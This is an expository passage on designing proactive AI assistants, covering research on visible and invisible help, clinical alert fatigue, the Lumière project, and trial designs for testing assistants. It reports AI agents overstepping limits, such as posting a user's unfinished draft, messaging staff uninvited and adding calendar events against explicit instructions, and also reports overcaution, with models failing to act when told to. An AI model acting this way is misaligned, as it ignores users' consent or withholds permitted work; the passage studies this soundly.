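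Profiling can also lead an assistant to hold back useful criticism. In *Feedback to Minorities* (Harber, 1998), white students commented on essays they believed either a Black or a white student had written, and were more lenient when they thought the writer was Black. An assistant that softened its comments for some groups would spare them some discomfort, but their finished work might be worse. These experiments all involved human helpers, so applying them to software is an inference. Users might take a program's guess less personally than a classmate's, or they might mind it more because the company makes the same guess about everyone like them.

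### Help that people do not notice

If help does harm through what it implies, it should do less harm when the recipient doesn't notice it. Bolger, Zuckerman and Kessler (2000) collected daily diaries from law graduates preparing for the bar exam and from their partners. Partners often reported giving support that the examinees did not report receiving. This "invisible support" helped examinees cope, while support they noticed made them feel worse.

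The diaries don't show anyone giving or overlooking support. *Social Support and Common Dyadic Coping in Couples' Dyadic Management* explains the usual criticism that researchers calculate invisible support from two people's reports and may be measuring something that didn't happen. When a partner reports help and the examinee doesn't, the partner may be exaggerating, or the examinee may have had a good day and forgotten the help. In the second case, the good mood would explain the missing report, rather than the unnoticed help explaining the good mood.

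In Bolger and Amarel's 2007 experiments, participants expected to give a speech, and a peer working with the researchers gave them either visible support or invisible support, which they would not recognise as support. The invisible support left them less distressed. Semmer and colleagues cite this work as evidence that invisible support avoids making people feel incompetent. They also cite other work that attributes its benefit to people not feeling judged.

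Later results are mixed. *The costs and benefits of practical and emotional support on adjustment* (2006) reports that practical support from partners was associated with less fatigue and more energy, while emotional support that examinees recognised was associated with more anger, anxiety and low mood. The study used diaries from the same 68 couples as the original research, who were facing the New York bar exam, so it is not an independent replication. Its results suggest that noticing help may make people feel worse mainly when the help is emotional, whereas most help from an office assistant is practical.

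In *Enacted support and golf-putting performance*, beginners who got advice they would not recognise as help putted better than those who got no support. They did somewhat better than beginners who got open advice, but that difference was not significant. Encouragement, however, worked best when it was explicit. Rutherford (2013), in *Attention and support visibility in the receipt of social support*, found little evidence for the predictions she tested, although some results fit the theory.

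*Positive and negative adjustment in couples undergoing infertility treatment* found that visible support, meaning support people knew they had received, was associated with less depression among these couples and had no apparent drawbacks. Maisel and Gable (2009) offer a possible explanation for the inconsistent findings on visible support. They argue that the effect of support depends on whether it makes someone feel understood and cared for, which visible support can also do. Even Zee and Bolger, in *Visible and Invisible Social Support*, treat invisible support as something people need only in some circumstances.

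### Quiet help and secret changes

An assistant could imitate invisible support by correcting Nina's six figures without telling her. On Monday she would say "20% growth" from memory while the slide behind her showed 25%. If the client asked about the difference, she couldn't explain it. And if the assistant had misread the table, nobody would have checked its corrections.

The bar exam couples are a poor model for this kind of help. A partner can cook dinner or keep the flat quiet while the examinee studies, but doesn't rewrite the exam answers. Software can give similar background help by saving a backup or holding back notifications. But Nina has to answer for what her slides say, so she has a right to know what the assistant changed, even if knowing makes her feel worse.

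An assistant can help quietly without hiding what it does. It can remove a double space without interrupting her, as long as it lists the change where she can find and undo it. If it changes a figure, it has to tell her before the deck goes out. Listing changes may lose some of the benefit of invisible support, since she will notice the help whenever she opens the list. But if she discovers a hidden correction, she may well wonder what else the assistant has changed, and checking the whole deck would take longer than reading one message.

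If invisible support works because nobody feels judged, a designer may be able to get some of the same benefit from visible help that everyone receives. A spreadsheet could show every user a short note beside the growth formula, explaining that the formula divides the increase by the earlier year's figure. Nina could use the note without anyone suggesting that she needed it.

### One message, rewritten

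Each rewrite improves the clumsy message with one more change. It keeps the earlier changes and offers the same help.

| Version | Message |
|---|---|
| Original | "You seem to be struggling with percentages. Don't worry, this is an easy one! Let me fix it for you." |
| About the task | "Six growth figures on this slide divide by the new year's sales instead of the old year's. Let me fix them." |
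| With a reason | "The arithmetic check that runs on every deck found six growth figures that divide by the new year's sales instead of the old year's. Let me fix them." |
| As a choice | "The arithmetic check that runs on every deck found six growth figures that divide by the new year's sales instead of the old year's. Correct them?" The buttons read "Correct" and "Leave as is", and closing the message counts as a no. |

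The first rewrite has the best evidence behind it, particularly for dropping "this is an easy one". Lee and Johnson assigned emotions at random, and helpers who gave advice with pride or contempt seemed less sincere than those who gave it with gratitude or sympathy. However, the study measured what people thought of the helper, not whether they felt less able, and the helpers were human. Dropping "You seem to be struggling" goes a little beyond the evidence. It follows from attribution theory and fits the results on assumptive help, but none of these experiments varied only whether the sentence described the person or the task.

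Rewording can't remove all of the sting, because Nina still learns she made a mistake. Hiding the mistake to protect her feelings would make the message less useful to her.

Giving a reason for the offer plausibly helps, but this has not been established. As attribution theory predicts, Nina may mind less if the assistant hasn't singled her out. Weinstein and colleagues showed that a stated motive can change how people feel about a human helper, but an automatic check is a different kind of reason. In Takebe and Murata's experiment, all the students heard that their task was harder than their partner's, so the results can't show whether that explanation helped. The reason also has to be true. If the check runs only on the decks of people the system rates as weak at arithmetic, the third message is a lie, and Nina may find out when Tom says he has never seen it.

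The evidence for offering a choice is mixed and depends on the choice's purpose. Harari and Amir found that an AI's offer threatened people about as much as its finished draft, so the two buttons probably won't make Nina feel more competent. But they let her keep her slide as it is until she has checked the sum, which is a good enough reason to include them. An easy "no" may also make the message less irritating, but the studies of wording did not test this.

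## Getting consent, handling refusals and keeping later help welcome

Suppose Nina chooses "Leave as is" because the deck is only a draft. The next day, the assistant finds a wrong total in a quotation she is about to send to a client and warns her. The warning won't help if she has got used to closing the assistant's messages unread.

Doctors and users of health apps have received prompts for weeks or years, and the software recorded what they did. These records can show how people respond to repeated messages, which experiments with a single imagined message can't.

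### Doctors who override their alerts

Electronic health records warn doctors about dangerous drug combinations and remind them about things such as overdue vaccinations. A doctor "overrides" an alert by dismissing it or not following it. Doctors have "alert fatigue" when they get so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they stop paying attention to them.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed about 1.27 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of clinics in and around New York. The typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted 19% of them. Clinicians accepted less than 1% of the drug alerts.

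Each additional reminder clinicians got per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when there are three per visit would accept 14% of four and 9.8% of five. The number accepted per visit would also fall, from 0.60 to 0.56 and then 0.49, so the extra reminders would be counterproductive. However, this compares different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. The number of visits a clinician handled in a year made no detectable difference to the acceptance rate.

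About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the same reminder about the same patient that year. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. This doesn't prove that saying no once makes people more likely to say no again, because the original reason often still applies. For example, a patient who got the vaccine at a pharmacy in March still doesn't need it in May. Whatever the cause, a designer who repeats rejected messages can expect most of them to be rejected again.

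Clinicians who saw a larger share of repeated reminders also accepted fewer reminders overall. Ancker and colleagues suggest that repeats wear people down, but ignoring reminders could also cause the repeats, because the vaccination remains overdue and the reminder comes back.

Researchers disagree about whether people stop responding to an alert simply because they have seen it for months. Ancker and colleagues followed six new reminders and found that responses peaked early and then declined for only one, which was for flu vaccination. That decline was probably because more patients had already had the vaccine by late in the season. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, found a steady decline in responses among 178 physicians who received alerts about a clinical trial that needed participants, but the physicians still responded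 to between 30% and 40% of the alerts after 36 weeks.

A high override rate doesn't by itself show alert fatigue, since doctors are right to override irrelevant alerts. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from the initial level. By that standard, Nina would have alert fatigue if she used to correct the real mistakes her assistant pointed out but had stopped doing so.

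*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* offers a warning for designers. In its survey, 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by their number and 55% admitted dismissing them without reading them. Physicians who don't read alerts can't tell which ones are useful. The researchers then removed two kinds of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly, which suggests those alerts had been interrupting doctors for very little benefit.

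Even so, doctors want some alerts. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* describes a doctor who disliked the alerts that appear when a patient's chart is opened, but wished for a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back.

### Wanted prompts can fade too

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages walking, provides stronger evidence that prompts lose their effect. *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports a six-week trial with 44 adults. Up to five times a day, at times the participants had chosen, the app randomly either sent a suggestion or sent nothing. The researchers counted each person's steps over the next half hour. Because the app randomized each time, they could compare half hours with and without a suggestion throughout the trial.

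At the start, a suggestion increased the step count by 66%, or 167 steps. The effect then diminished, and averaged only 14%, or 35 steps, over the whole trial. Suggestions to go for a walk increased the count by an average of 24%. Suggestions to sit less had no detectable effect, so the app could probably have dropped them without reducing step counts.

*Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* describes a similar decline in another six-week trial, in which students received motivational text messages.

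The people in the HeartSteps trial had volunteered and picked their own times, so resentment probably doesn't explain the decline. The novelty may have worn off, or they may have already fitted in the easy walks. So if people respond less to an assistant after a month, its designer can't assume they have come to dislike it.

### The Office Assistant and the research behind it

Microsoft's Office Assistant, best known as the animated paper clip Clippy, is the standard example of unwelcome software help. It appeared in Office 97 and grew out of the Lumière research project, which was meant to interrupt people much more carefully.

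*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes an early study from the project, which began in 1993. People worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen and typed advice, which the users believed came from an experimental help system. When the advice was wrong, many users still took it seriously and tried the features it mentioned. The experts saw this, concluded that they had guessed the user's goal correctly, and sent more advice based on the same wrong guess. With practice, they offered advice less readily and began to phrase it conditionally, as in "if you are trying to do x". A modern assistant could make the experts' original mistake by treating every click on a suggestion as proof that the suggestion was useful.

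The researchers then built software that estimated the probability that a user would welcome help, from signs such as a pause or a search through several menus. Horvitz's *Lumiere Project* describes how their prototypes limited interruptions. Each offer came with a "volume control" slider that users could move towards "bother me less" or "bother me more" to change the threshold for offering help. The offer appeared in a small window that did not stop them typing and, like LookOut's character, disappeared with an apology if they ignored it. Another version monitored the user's activity in the background and produced a list of recommended reading only when the user asked for it.

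Microsoft used Lumière's methods in the Office Assistant to interpret users' questions, but used a fairly simple set of rules for unsolicited tips. The Lumière researchers had worried that this would distract people, and hoped that later versions would use their own approach and windows that users didn't have to dismiss.

This account comes from a researcher whose design Microsoft left out, and it includes no experiment comparing that design with what Microsoft shipped. Lumière might have annoyed people too, since inferring what someone wants when they pause is difficult even for an expert watching the screen. The slider is still a good idea because it gives irritated users an alternative to switching off all help.

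### An AI teammate at Google

In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), who work at Google, studied Team Agent, an assistant that fellow employees had built and introduced to more than 20 Google teams. Over five months, people and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns. In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 users from 11 of the teams.

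Team Agent had its own account, and teams could give it access to their chats, documents and lists of software bugs, much as they would a new colleague. It answered requests, but it also filed bugs, commented on documents and sent private messages without being asked.

Many of Team Agent's mistakes came from not knowing unwritten rules. One participant had an unfinished poster in a shared folder and told colleagues in the chat that it was going well. Team Agent promptly posted a link to it. The agent had permission to open the folder, but the participant had never agreed to let it show the poster to the team. In another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 bugs, which engineers normally handle. It also left so many comments on one team's documents that developers spent much of a morning dealing with them. The comments often mistook an older version for an error.

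The private messages about tone upset people most. Team Agent missed the sarcasm in a joke and wrote to one employee to object to its language and mood. This "freaked" out a teammate. Another participant felt a "need to be super positive all the time" to avoid complaints from the agent.

Yet people valued some very similar interventions. One participant appreciated the agent's suggestion to turn a long exchange into a meeting. The agent also asked two people who were dominating a 1,500-person chat to move to a side thread, and warned someone whose work had drifted from the team's plan. It found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried. It also found a design document that had been lost in the chat for a month, and the document's author then got it approved. That help was requested, though, because a technical lead had asked for suitable documents.

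### Signed forms and forgotten consent

Team Agent's consent procedures were good on paper, but one participant who disliked the agent's private messages could not "remember anyone on the team saying we accept being DM'd". Every team member had signed an agreement before the agent joined, and each team could keep an "allow list" of people the agent could message privately. Anyone could also stop the agent reading a message, document or bug by tagging it #NoAgent.

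That person may have forgotten, or an administrator may have put them on the list without a proper explanation. Either way, the signed form didn't secure informed consent. People who sign a general form before seeing the tool work can hardly picture getting a private message about their jokes.

Participants who felt they had a say in how their team used the agent were more patient with its faults. One who felt it had been "thrust upon us" disliked nearly everything it did unprompted. This fits reactance, but people enthusiastic about AI are also more likely to help bring it into their team, and may forgive its faults more readily anyway.

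The agent did not always handle refusals well, either. When an engineering lead told it in a team channel to "stop talking", it sent the lead a private message asking them to give such feedback privately. The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot. Someone already irritated would probably have been infuriated to ask for silence and get another message. Another participant said the agent would agree to respond less, but that they had no idea where it stored the instruction.

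Some people turned away from later help in ways that would not be recorded as switching Team Agent off. One began ignoring it early on, after learning "not to trust it". Others moved sensitive conversations to chats without the agent, where it could not help even if they needed it.

### Earning the right to act

Several participants thought Team Agent started with too much freedom. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Another compared it with a junior employee, who gets easy tasks first and harder ones after doing those well. Qadri and colleagues recommend that designers take this approach, often called earned autonomy, by giving an assistant few powers at first and more as it proves reliable.

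Some teams had already tried it by limiting the agent to low-stakes tasks in their own chats, where they could easily correct mistakes. But a good record on one kind of task may be weak evidence of how an agent will do on another. One participant pointed out that an agent can be excellent at debugging and still get all the social norms wrong, which is rare in people. Filing 50 bugs correctly would be a reason to let Team Agent file the next one, but not to let it decide who should see an unfinished poster.

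Nobody has compared earned autonomy with full autonomy from the start, so the case for earned autonomy rests on interviews with 17 people. All of them worked at a company where employees are unusually keen to try new AI, and eight had used the agent for a month or less. The researchers deliberately chose people with both good and bad opinions of it, so the interviews can't show how common either was. They also relied on participants' memories and did not check the logs to see whether people really used their team chats less. The interviewers had not built the agent and kept the raw interviews from those who had, which should have made it easier for participants to be frank, although they were still discussing their own employer's product.

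### Correct help that ignored an instruction

People may have lost trust in Team Agent because some of its interventions were wrong. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an assistant's help is correct but goes further than the user wanted, or not far enough. The paper distinguishes three levels of help, in which the assistant prepares something without showing it, suggests it and waits, or carries it out without asking.

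The researchers built Proactivity-Gym, a set of simulated situations lasting several days, to test AI models. They also showed situations like these to 30 people, mostly students, who already used AI several days a week. In one, a user taking a language class tells an assistant to get confirmation before adding any review session to the calendar. The assistant asks first on day 2, but on day 4 it adds a session and a reminder without asking, even though the user has just repeated the instruction. The session is useful and doesn't clash with anything.

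Participants imagined being the user and rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7. When an assistant that had respected the user's preference then ignored it, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points. When an assistant went back to respecting the preference, trust rose by 1.27. When the assistant respected the preference, ignored it and then respected it again, trust began at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. Participants still rated the final action 4.71 out of 5 for appropriateness, so they seem to have lowered their expectations of what the assistant would do next.

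The participants also chose between an assistant that followed the user's instruction but left out some details and one that ignored the instruction but did complete work. They chose the obedient assistant 68% of the time when the user had asked to approve everything first, but only 15% of the time when the user had told the assistant to go ahead without asking. An unnecessary question therefore bothered people much less than an unauthorised action.

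Trust also fell when an assistant kept asking for approval after the user had told it not to. "I stopped trusting it after it asked the user again twice," one participant wrote. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by having the assistant ask about everything.

In the simulations, the nine AI models were poor at judging how far to go. With extended reasoning switched off, the best model, Claude Opus 5, matched the user's preference 52% of the time, and the others did so between 39% and 51% of the time. The models were often too cautious. When the user had told them to act, they ended without a valid attempt in 77% of cases.

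The size of the drop in trust is uncertain. Participants read about someone else's calendar, and the survey asked them directly whether acting without approval had been appropriate, which would have drawn their attention to the broken instruction. In real use, some people might not notice it, or might just be glad of the review session. The simulated week was also too short to show whether trust would recover fully after a month of good behaviour.

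### What an unwanted offer costs later

Even a small chance of losing the user for good can matter more than the brief irritation an unwanted offer causes. Suppose, as an invented figure, that each unwanted offer has a 2% chance of making Nina switch the feature off. Nobody has measured the real chance for an assistant like hers.

A busy assistant makes Nina four useful and six unwanted offers a week. If each unwanted offer has a 2% chance of making her switch it off, the chance that she still has it on after a week is 0.98⁶, or about 88.6%, which leaves an 11.4% chance that she has switched it off. On average she keeps it on for 1 / 0.114 ≈ 8.8 weeks and gets 4 × 8.8 ≈ 35 useful offers.

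A more selective assistant makes three useful offers and one unwanted offer a week. Its weekly chance of losing her is 2%, so it keeps her for 50 weeks on average and makes 3 × 50 = 150 useful offers. That is one fewer useful offer a week, but more than four times as many in total.

The selective assistant takes a while to get ahead, though.

| Average number of useful offers after | Busy assistant | Selective assistant |
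|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 13.5 | 11.6 |
| 8 weeks | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| 1 year | 35 | 98 |

A company that tried both versions for a month would probably choose the wrong one.

The risk of losing the user also raises the threshold for acting. In the earlier calendar example, a wanted offer gained 6 points and an unwanted one lost 2, so the threshold was 25%. With those values, the selective assistant is worth 3 × 6 − 2 = 16 points a week, or 800 over 50 weeks. If an unwanted offer also carries a 2% chance of losing those 800 points, its expected loss rises by 16 points to 18, and the threshold becomes 18 / (18 + 6), or 75%.

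These calculations assume that useful offers never make up for unwanted ones and that Nina never turns the feature back on. Both assumptions are probably too pessimistic. But she may also stop reading the offers long before she turns them off, as many of the physicians did with their alerts, and the assistant would then lose her attention sooner than calculated.

### Separate permissions for suggesting and acting

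The following procedures are inferences from this evidence, and nobody has tested them together. The first is for the assistant to ask separately for permission to suggest something and permission to do it. Oh and colleagues' levels can be set for each kind of task.

| Task | What Nina might allow |
|---|---|
| Checking figures | Prepare: check in the background and save the results until she has a full draft |
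| Correcting a figure | Suggest: show the correction and wait |
| Removing double spaces | Act: make the change and list it |
| Posting a link to her draft | Suggest: ask every time, even if the assistant can already open the file |

Nina shouldn't have to fill in this table on her first day. The assistant can start by making suggestions, then ask for permission to act once she has seen what it would do. After she has accepted 20 spacing corrections, for example, it could ask, "Make these without asking from now on?" She would know what she was agreeing to, which Team Agent's users may not have known when they signed their forms.

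Twenty good corrections are not much evidence, however. An assistant that gets 14% of them wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 20 right in a row. That much evidence may be enough for double spaces, which Nina can easily restore, but it is far too little for figures that go to a client. If she later undoes several of the automatic changes, the assistant should go back to suggesting them.

In a team, an administrator can decide which folders an assistant may open, but each person should decide whether it may message them privately. The assistant should get that permission where the person already uses the assistant, and every private message should include a way to opt out of future ones.

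### Remembering a no

Vargas (2026), in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, complains that software that promises to understand people "still can't remember when we've said no". Horvitz recommended in 1999 that assistants remember recent interactions with the user. The difficulty is working out how much each refusal covers.

| What Nina does | What she has refused | When the assistant may raise it again |
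|---|---|---|
| Chooses "Not now" | An interruption at this moment | Once, at a later natural break |
| Chooses "Leave as is", or closes the message | This correction | If the figures change, or she is about to send the deck |
| Chooses "Stop checking growth figures" | This kind of suggestion | When she turns it back on |
| Chooses "Don't message me" | All private messages from the assistant | When she turns them back on |

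If it isn't clear how much a user meant to refuse, the assistant should assume the narrower refusal. It should also keep a list of her refusals where she can read and change it. Otherwise she can't tell what it has recorded, just as the Team Agent user had no idea whether "respond less" had been recorded anywhere.

After a refusal, the assistant should simply stop. It shouldn't ask for a reason each time, since that turns one interruption into two.

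### Undoing what the assistant did

A good undo button makes it safer to let an assistant act. According to Qadri and colleagues, when Team Agent made a series of edits in a shared document, people had no easy way to isolate and reverse them. Nina needs a button that reverses the assistant's changes and keeps whatever she has written since. If she could have reversed Tom's rewrite that way, she would have lost much less of her weekend.

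If a user undoes a change, the assistant should treat that as a refusal and not make the same change again the next day. But undoing a change can't reverse all its effects, such as colleagues having seen an unfinished poster or a vice-president having received notifications, so the assistant should still ask before irreversible actions, however good its record.

### When to ask again

The evidence from the clinics suggests that repeating a rejected offer is usually pointless unless something has changed. In Nina's case, the change is that she is about to send the deck. She may have been happy to leave the six growth figures uncorrected in a draft, but she probably doesn't want a client to see them that way. The assistant can remind her once, saying what is new: "These six figures are still uncorrected, and this version is going to the client." If she sends the deck anyway, the assistant should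 not bring the matter up again.

If nothing has changed, the assistant can wait longer after each refusal, perhaps a week after the first and a month after the second, and then stop asking. Nobody has established the best intervals. Asking less often gives a user who has changed her mind fewer chances to say yes, so she needs an easy way to find the offer herself.

When a user refuses one kind of help, the assistant should still warn them about something far more serious. Even if Nina has turned off the growth checks, the assistant should still hold an email that contains another client's prices. She should know from the start that it will do this, and the exception should cover very few cases. If a company also uses the exception to announce new features, she will soon close the serious warnings unread too.

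## Testing with users whether the help did good

To find out whether Nina's assistant does her any good, the company that makes it has to compare people who get the help with similar people who don't. The logs might show that she accepted 60 corrections last month, but not what her decks would have looked like without them.

### Why usage logs mislead

People who ask for help differ from people who don't. In *Hints*, Razzaq and Heffernan had 72 pupils aged 12 to 14 practise algebra with a tutoring program. When the pupils had to ask for hints, those weaker at maths asked for 11 on average and the stronger ones for 5.4. Someone who saw only the program's log and the pupils' exam results would find that heavy users of hints did worse, and might wrongly blame the hints.

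Logs can also make an assistant look more helpful than it is. *Evolving with AI* (2026) found that the amount of code typed grew faster among developers who used AI than among those who didn't. But the developers had chosen whether to use it, and those who did may have been busier or more ambitious anyway. They may also have typed more code without getting more done.

Acceptance rates can overstate how much the assistant helped. Nina may accept a headline she was about to type herself, or one that is worse than her own would have been, and both count as successes in the log. Suppose she would have made 40 of last month's 60 corrections herself before sending the decks, and another 5 replaced a right figure with a wrong one. The assistant then fixed 15 mistakes she would have missed and introduced 5, a net gain of 10.

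People also accept suggestions they haven't judged yet. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2022), programmers accepted 98% of the suggestions they saw while putting off thinking until later, but only 12% of those they saw while thinking about what new code to write. Training an assistant to maximise acceptance could therefore make it worse. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) found that using acceptance to decide which suggestions to display can lower their quality.

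Logs may not even correctly record who used AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that, according to a company's usage data, 113 developers had never adopted its AI coding tools, but 36 of them had submitted work labelled as created by AI.

### Four groups, assigned at random

Random assignment solves the first problem because chance decides who gets which kind of help. A trial of Nina's assistant could give office workers the same half-finished deck, with 12 planted mistakes, and randomly assign each person to one of four groups.

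| Group | What the assistant does about a mistake |
|---|---|
| No help | Nothing, even if the person would like to ask |
| Help on request | Corrects it if the person asks |
| Offered help | Says what it has found and asks whether to correct it |
| Imposed help | Corrects it and says that it has done so |

Comparing any of the last three groups with the first shows whether the help did any good. Comparing requested with offered help shows whether it matters if the user or the assistant starts, and comparing offered with imposed help shows how much the chance to decline matters.

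Researchers should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who declined every offer of help. If they dropped those people, they would be comparing everyone in the no-help group with only the people who wanted help. They should also check that the no-help group isn't using another AI. Recruitment can distort the result too, since people who hate working without AI may refuse to join a trial that could take it away.

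In *Does autonomy help Help?*, Cody, Maniktala and colleagues ran a similar trial, but without a no-help group, with 94 university students learning to write logical proofs. All the students could ask for hints. One group got only the hints they asked for. The program also asked a second group "Would you like a suggestion?" after about every third step, and gave a third group unrequested hints on 40–50% of steps. All three groups then solved four harder problems without hints.

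| | On request | Also offered | Also imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | 27 | 38 |
| Average hints received in training | 19 | 35 | 51 |
| Minutes on the unaided test | 37 | 43 | 34 |

The students who were offered help took longest on the test, although only their difference from the imposed group was statistically significant. This result suggests that designers should test offers rather than assume they are a safe compromise between waiting and acting. The repeated question may have distracted the students, or they may have judged poorly when to say yes. The trial can't settle this, partly because the groups received such different amounts of help.

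Razzaq and Heffernan's experiment had a different result. Each pupil worked on one topic with hints on request and on another with hints that appeared after every mistake. Pupils improved by about 14 percentage points with requested hints and 4 with automatic ones. The effect size was 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.74, so the true advantage of requested hints could be tiny or large. The pupils had also used hints on request all year, but had only one lesson to get used to automatic hints.

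### Giving every group the same help

If the imposed group gets better corrections than the group that has to ask, the researchers can't tell whether people responded to the corrections or to how they were delivered. The simplest precaution is to write the help in advance. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used a simulated AI that always gave a correct clue to a logic puzzle, so differences in clue quality could not explain differences between groups. In the trial with the deck, the researchers would write one correction for each of the 12 mistakes and use it in every group. But real assistants make errors, so a trial with perfect help will make the assistant look better than it is.

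The groups may still get different amounts of help. A yoked design prevents this by pairing people and giving one of them, unasked, whatever help the other requested. *Meta-analytic findings of the self-controlled motor learning literature* (McKay, Yantha and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example from 1997, in which people threw tennis balls at a target with their weaker hand. One group could ask for video feedback on their throws at any time. Each person in another group got feedback on the schedule that a partner in the first group had chosen. On a later test, the people who had chosen their own feedback threw more accurately and with better form, but each group had only 12 people.

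In a test of the assistant, suppose Maya is in the request group and asks for help on slides 2 and 5. Her partner in the offered group is offered help on reaching each of those slides, and her partner in the imposed group finds the same two corrections already made. Matching the help by slide is better than matching it by time, because a slower partner might still be on slide 1 when Maya asks about slide 2. If Maya doesn't ask for help, her partners get no offers or corrections, and all three stay in the analysis.

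Maya has to go first, but giving her role to whoever turns up first could spoil the random assignment, because early volunteers may be keener than late ones. McKay and colleagues found that most papers reported random assignment without explaining how this problem was handled. The researchers can avoid it by enrolling four people at a time and drawing lots for their roles before anyone begins.

Yoking gives both people the same help, but it may not be equally useful to them. Maya asked about slide 2 because she was stuck there, while her partner may already have spotted the mistake. If the partner does worse, it could be because they didn't choose the help or because it didn't fit their needs. Planting the same mistakes in everyone's deck reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A company that wants to test the product it will sell should also include a group in which the assistant decides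 when to step in.

### Randomising moments instead of people

A micro-randomised trial randomly assigns moments, rather than people, to different kinds of help. Each time the assistant could help, the software chooses at random whether the assistant stays silent, makes an offer or acts. One person may be randomised hundreds or even thousands of times, according to *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015). The trial of the HeartSteps walking app used this design.

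Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021), in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions*, describe what researchers must decide before a trial starts. They must choose the moments at which the software randomly chooses between options, such as sending a message or not, and exclude moments when a message would be unsafe or pointless, such as when someone is driving. They must also choose an outcome that the message could soon affect. The options need not be equally likely, and giving the less burdensome ones a higher probability spares people some interruptions.

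Suppose the assistant finds 50 mistakes on slides for each of 60 people. It stays silent about 60% of the mistakes, offers to help with 20% and corrects the other 20%. Ten minutes after each one, the researchers check whether the slide is right.

| At this moment the assistant… | Moments | Slide right ten minutes later |
|---|---|---|
| stayed silent | 1,800 | 40% |
| made an offer | 600 | 55% |
| corrected the mistake | 600 | 70% |

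In these invented figures, an offer raises the chance of a correct slide by 15 percentage points and a correction raises it by 30. Statisticians call each difference a causal excursion effect. It is the average result after the assistant gives one of these kinds of help at a given moment, minus the average result after it stays silent. Everything before that moment still follows the trial's random schedule. The researchers can calculate the effect separately for mornings and afternoons, or for the first and fourth weeks, to learn when offers work best.

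The result depends on that schedule. This assistant spoke up at 40% of the available moments, so the trial can show whether speaking slightly more or less often would help, but not what would happen if it spoke every time. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) explains this dependence and gives a way to calculate the sample size for trials like this one, with several options and a yes-or-no outcome.

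The trial also can't show which option made people less able to work alone a month later, because everybody got all three. Resentment that builds up is hard to trace for the same reason. If an imposed correction annoys Nina on Monday, she may turn down a good offer on Tuesday, and the simple comparison would make offers look worse. To study lasting effects, researchers have to assign each person to one option for the whole trial. They can combine this with repeated randomisation, as in BariFit, a weight-maintenance programme that Qian and colleagues describe, which randomised some parts once per person and others repeatedly.

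Most of these trials have studied health apps, but *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) used the design to test an AI system.

### What to measure, and when

Satisfaction is easy to measure, but measuring it can't replace measuring the other outcomes. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people programmed with help from seven AI models, and their preferences did not correlate with how well they performed.

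| Outcome | When | How |
|---|---|---|
| Result and time | During the task | Mistakes corrected, correct figures spoiled, minutes spent |
| Self-threat | Straight afterwards | Agreement from 1 to 7 that the assistant "Makes me question my competence" or "Is challenging my ability" |
| Need frustration | Straight afterwards | Agreement that "I could not do this task my own way" or "I doubted I could do it well" |
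| Unaided performance | A week later, and again after a month | A similar deck with new mistakes and no assistant |
| Uptake of later offers | Over the following weeks | The same offers to every group, some useful and some not |

The self-threat items come from Harari and Amir, whose five-item scale also includes "Makes me anxious" and "Is challenging my status". People's answers to the five items agreed closely in the first experiment, with an internal consistency of .92 out of a maximum of 1. The need-frustration items in the table are invented examples. Published questionnaires on need frustration usually ask about someone's work or life in general, so the researchers would have to adapt one to a single session and try it out first. The items should not mention help, or the groups could differ simply because one of them got help it hadn't asked for.

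People in the no-help group can't say whether the assistant made them question their competence, so the study needs a question that all four groups can answer, such as how good they think they are at checking a deck. Everyone should answer it before seeing a score, since a bad score could hurt their confidence more than the help did.

The second deck, used for the unaided test, must be similar enough to the first for the practice to matter but contain different mistakes, so nobody can answer from memory. Testing everyone briefly before the trial shows whether the groups started out equal. Liu and colleagues removed the AI without warning, which gave people no chance to prepare. But they tested people immediately after the practice, so the test can't show how long the effect lasts. McKay and colleagues included only experiments that waited at least 24 hours before the final test.

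How long after the help users are tested can change the conclusion. *Self-Controlled Feedback and Behavioral Outcomes in Motor Skill Learning* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) pooled experiments comparing people who chose when to get feedback with partners who got it on the same schedule without choosing. At the end of practice, the two groups performed about equally well (a nonsignificant difference of 0.18 standard deviations). On later tests, the people who had chosen did better by 0.70 standard deviations. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers found signs that small studies with disappointing results were missing. Still, a trial that stopped at the end of practice could not have detected a lasting difference.

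Harari and Amir measured willingness to accept help with statements such as "I would use the help from ChatGPT". In a trial with a working assistant, researchers can observe whether people actually accept it. If half of the later offers are useful and half are not, people should ideally accept the useful ones and turn down the rest. Accepting every offer would suggest that they have stopped checking. The useless offers should be harmless, and the researchers should explain them to participants afterwards.

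### Five weeks with an AI teammate

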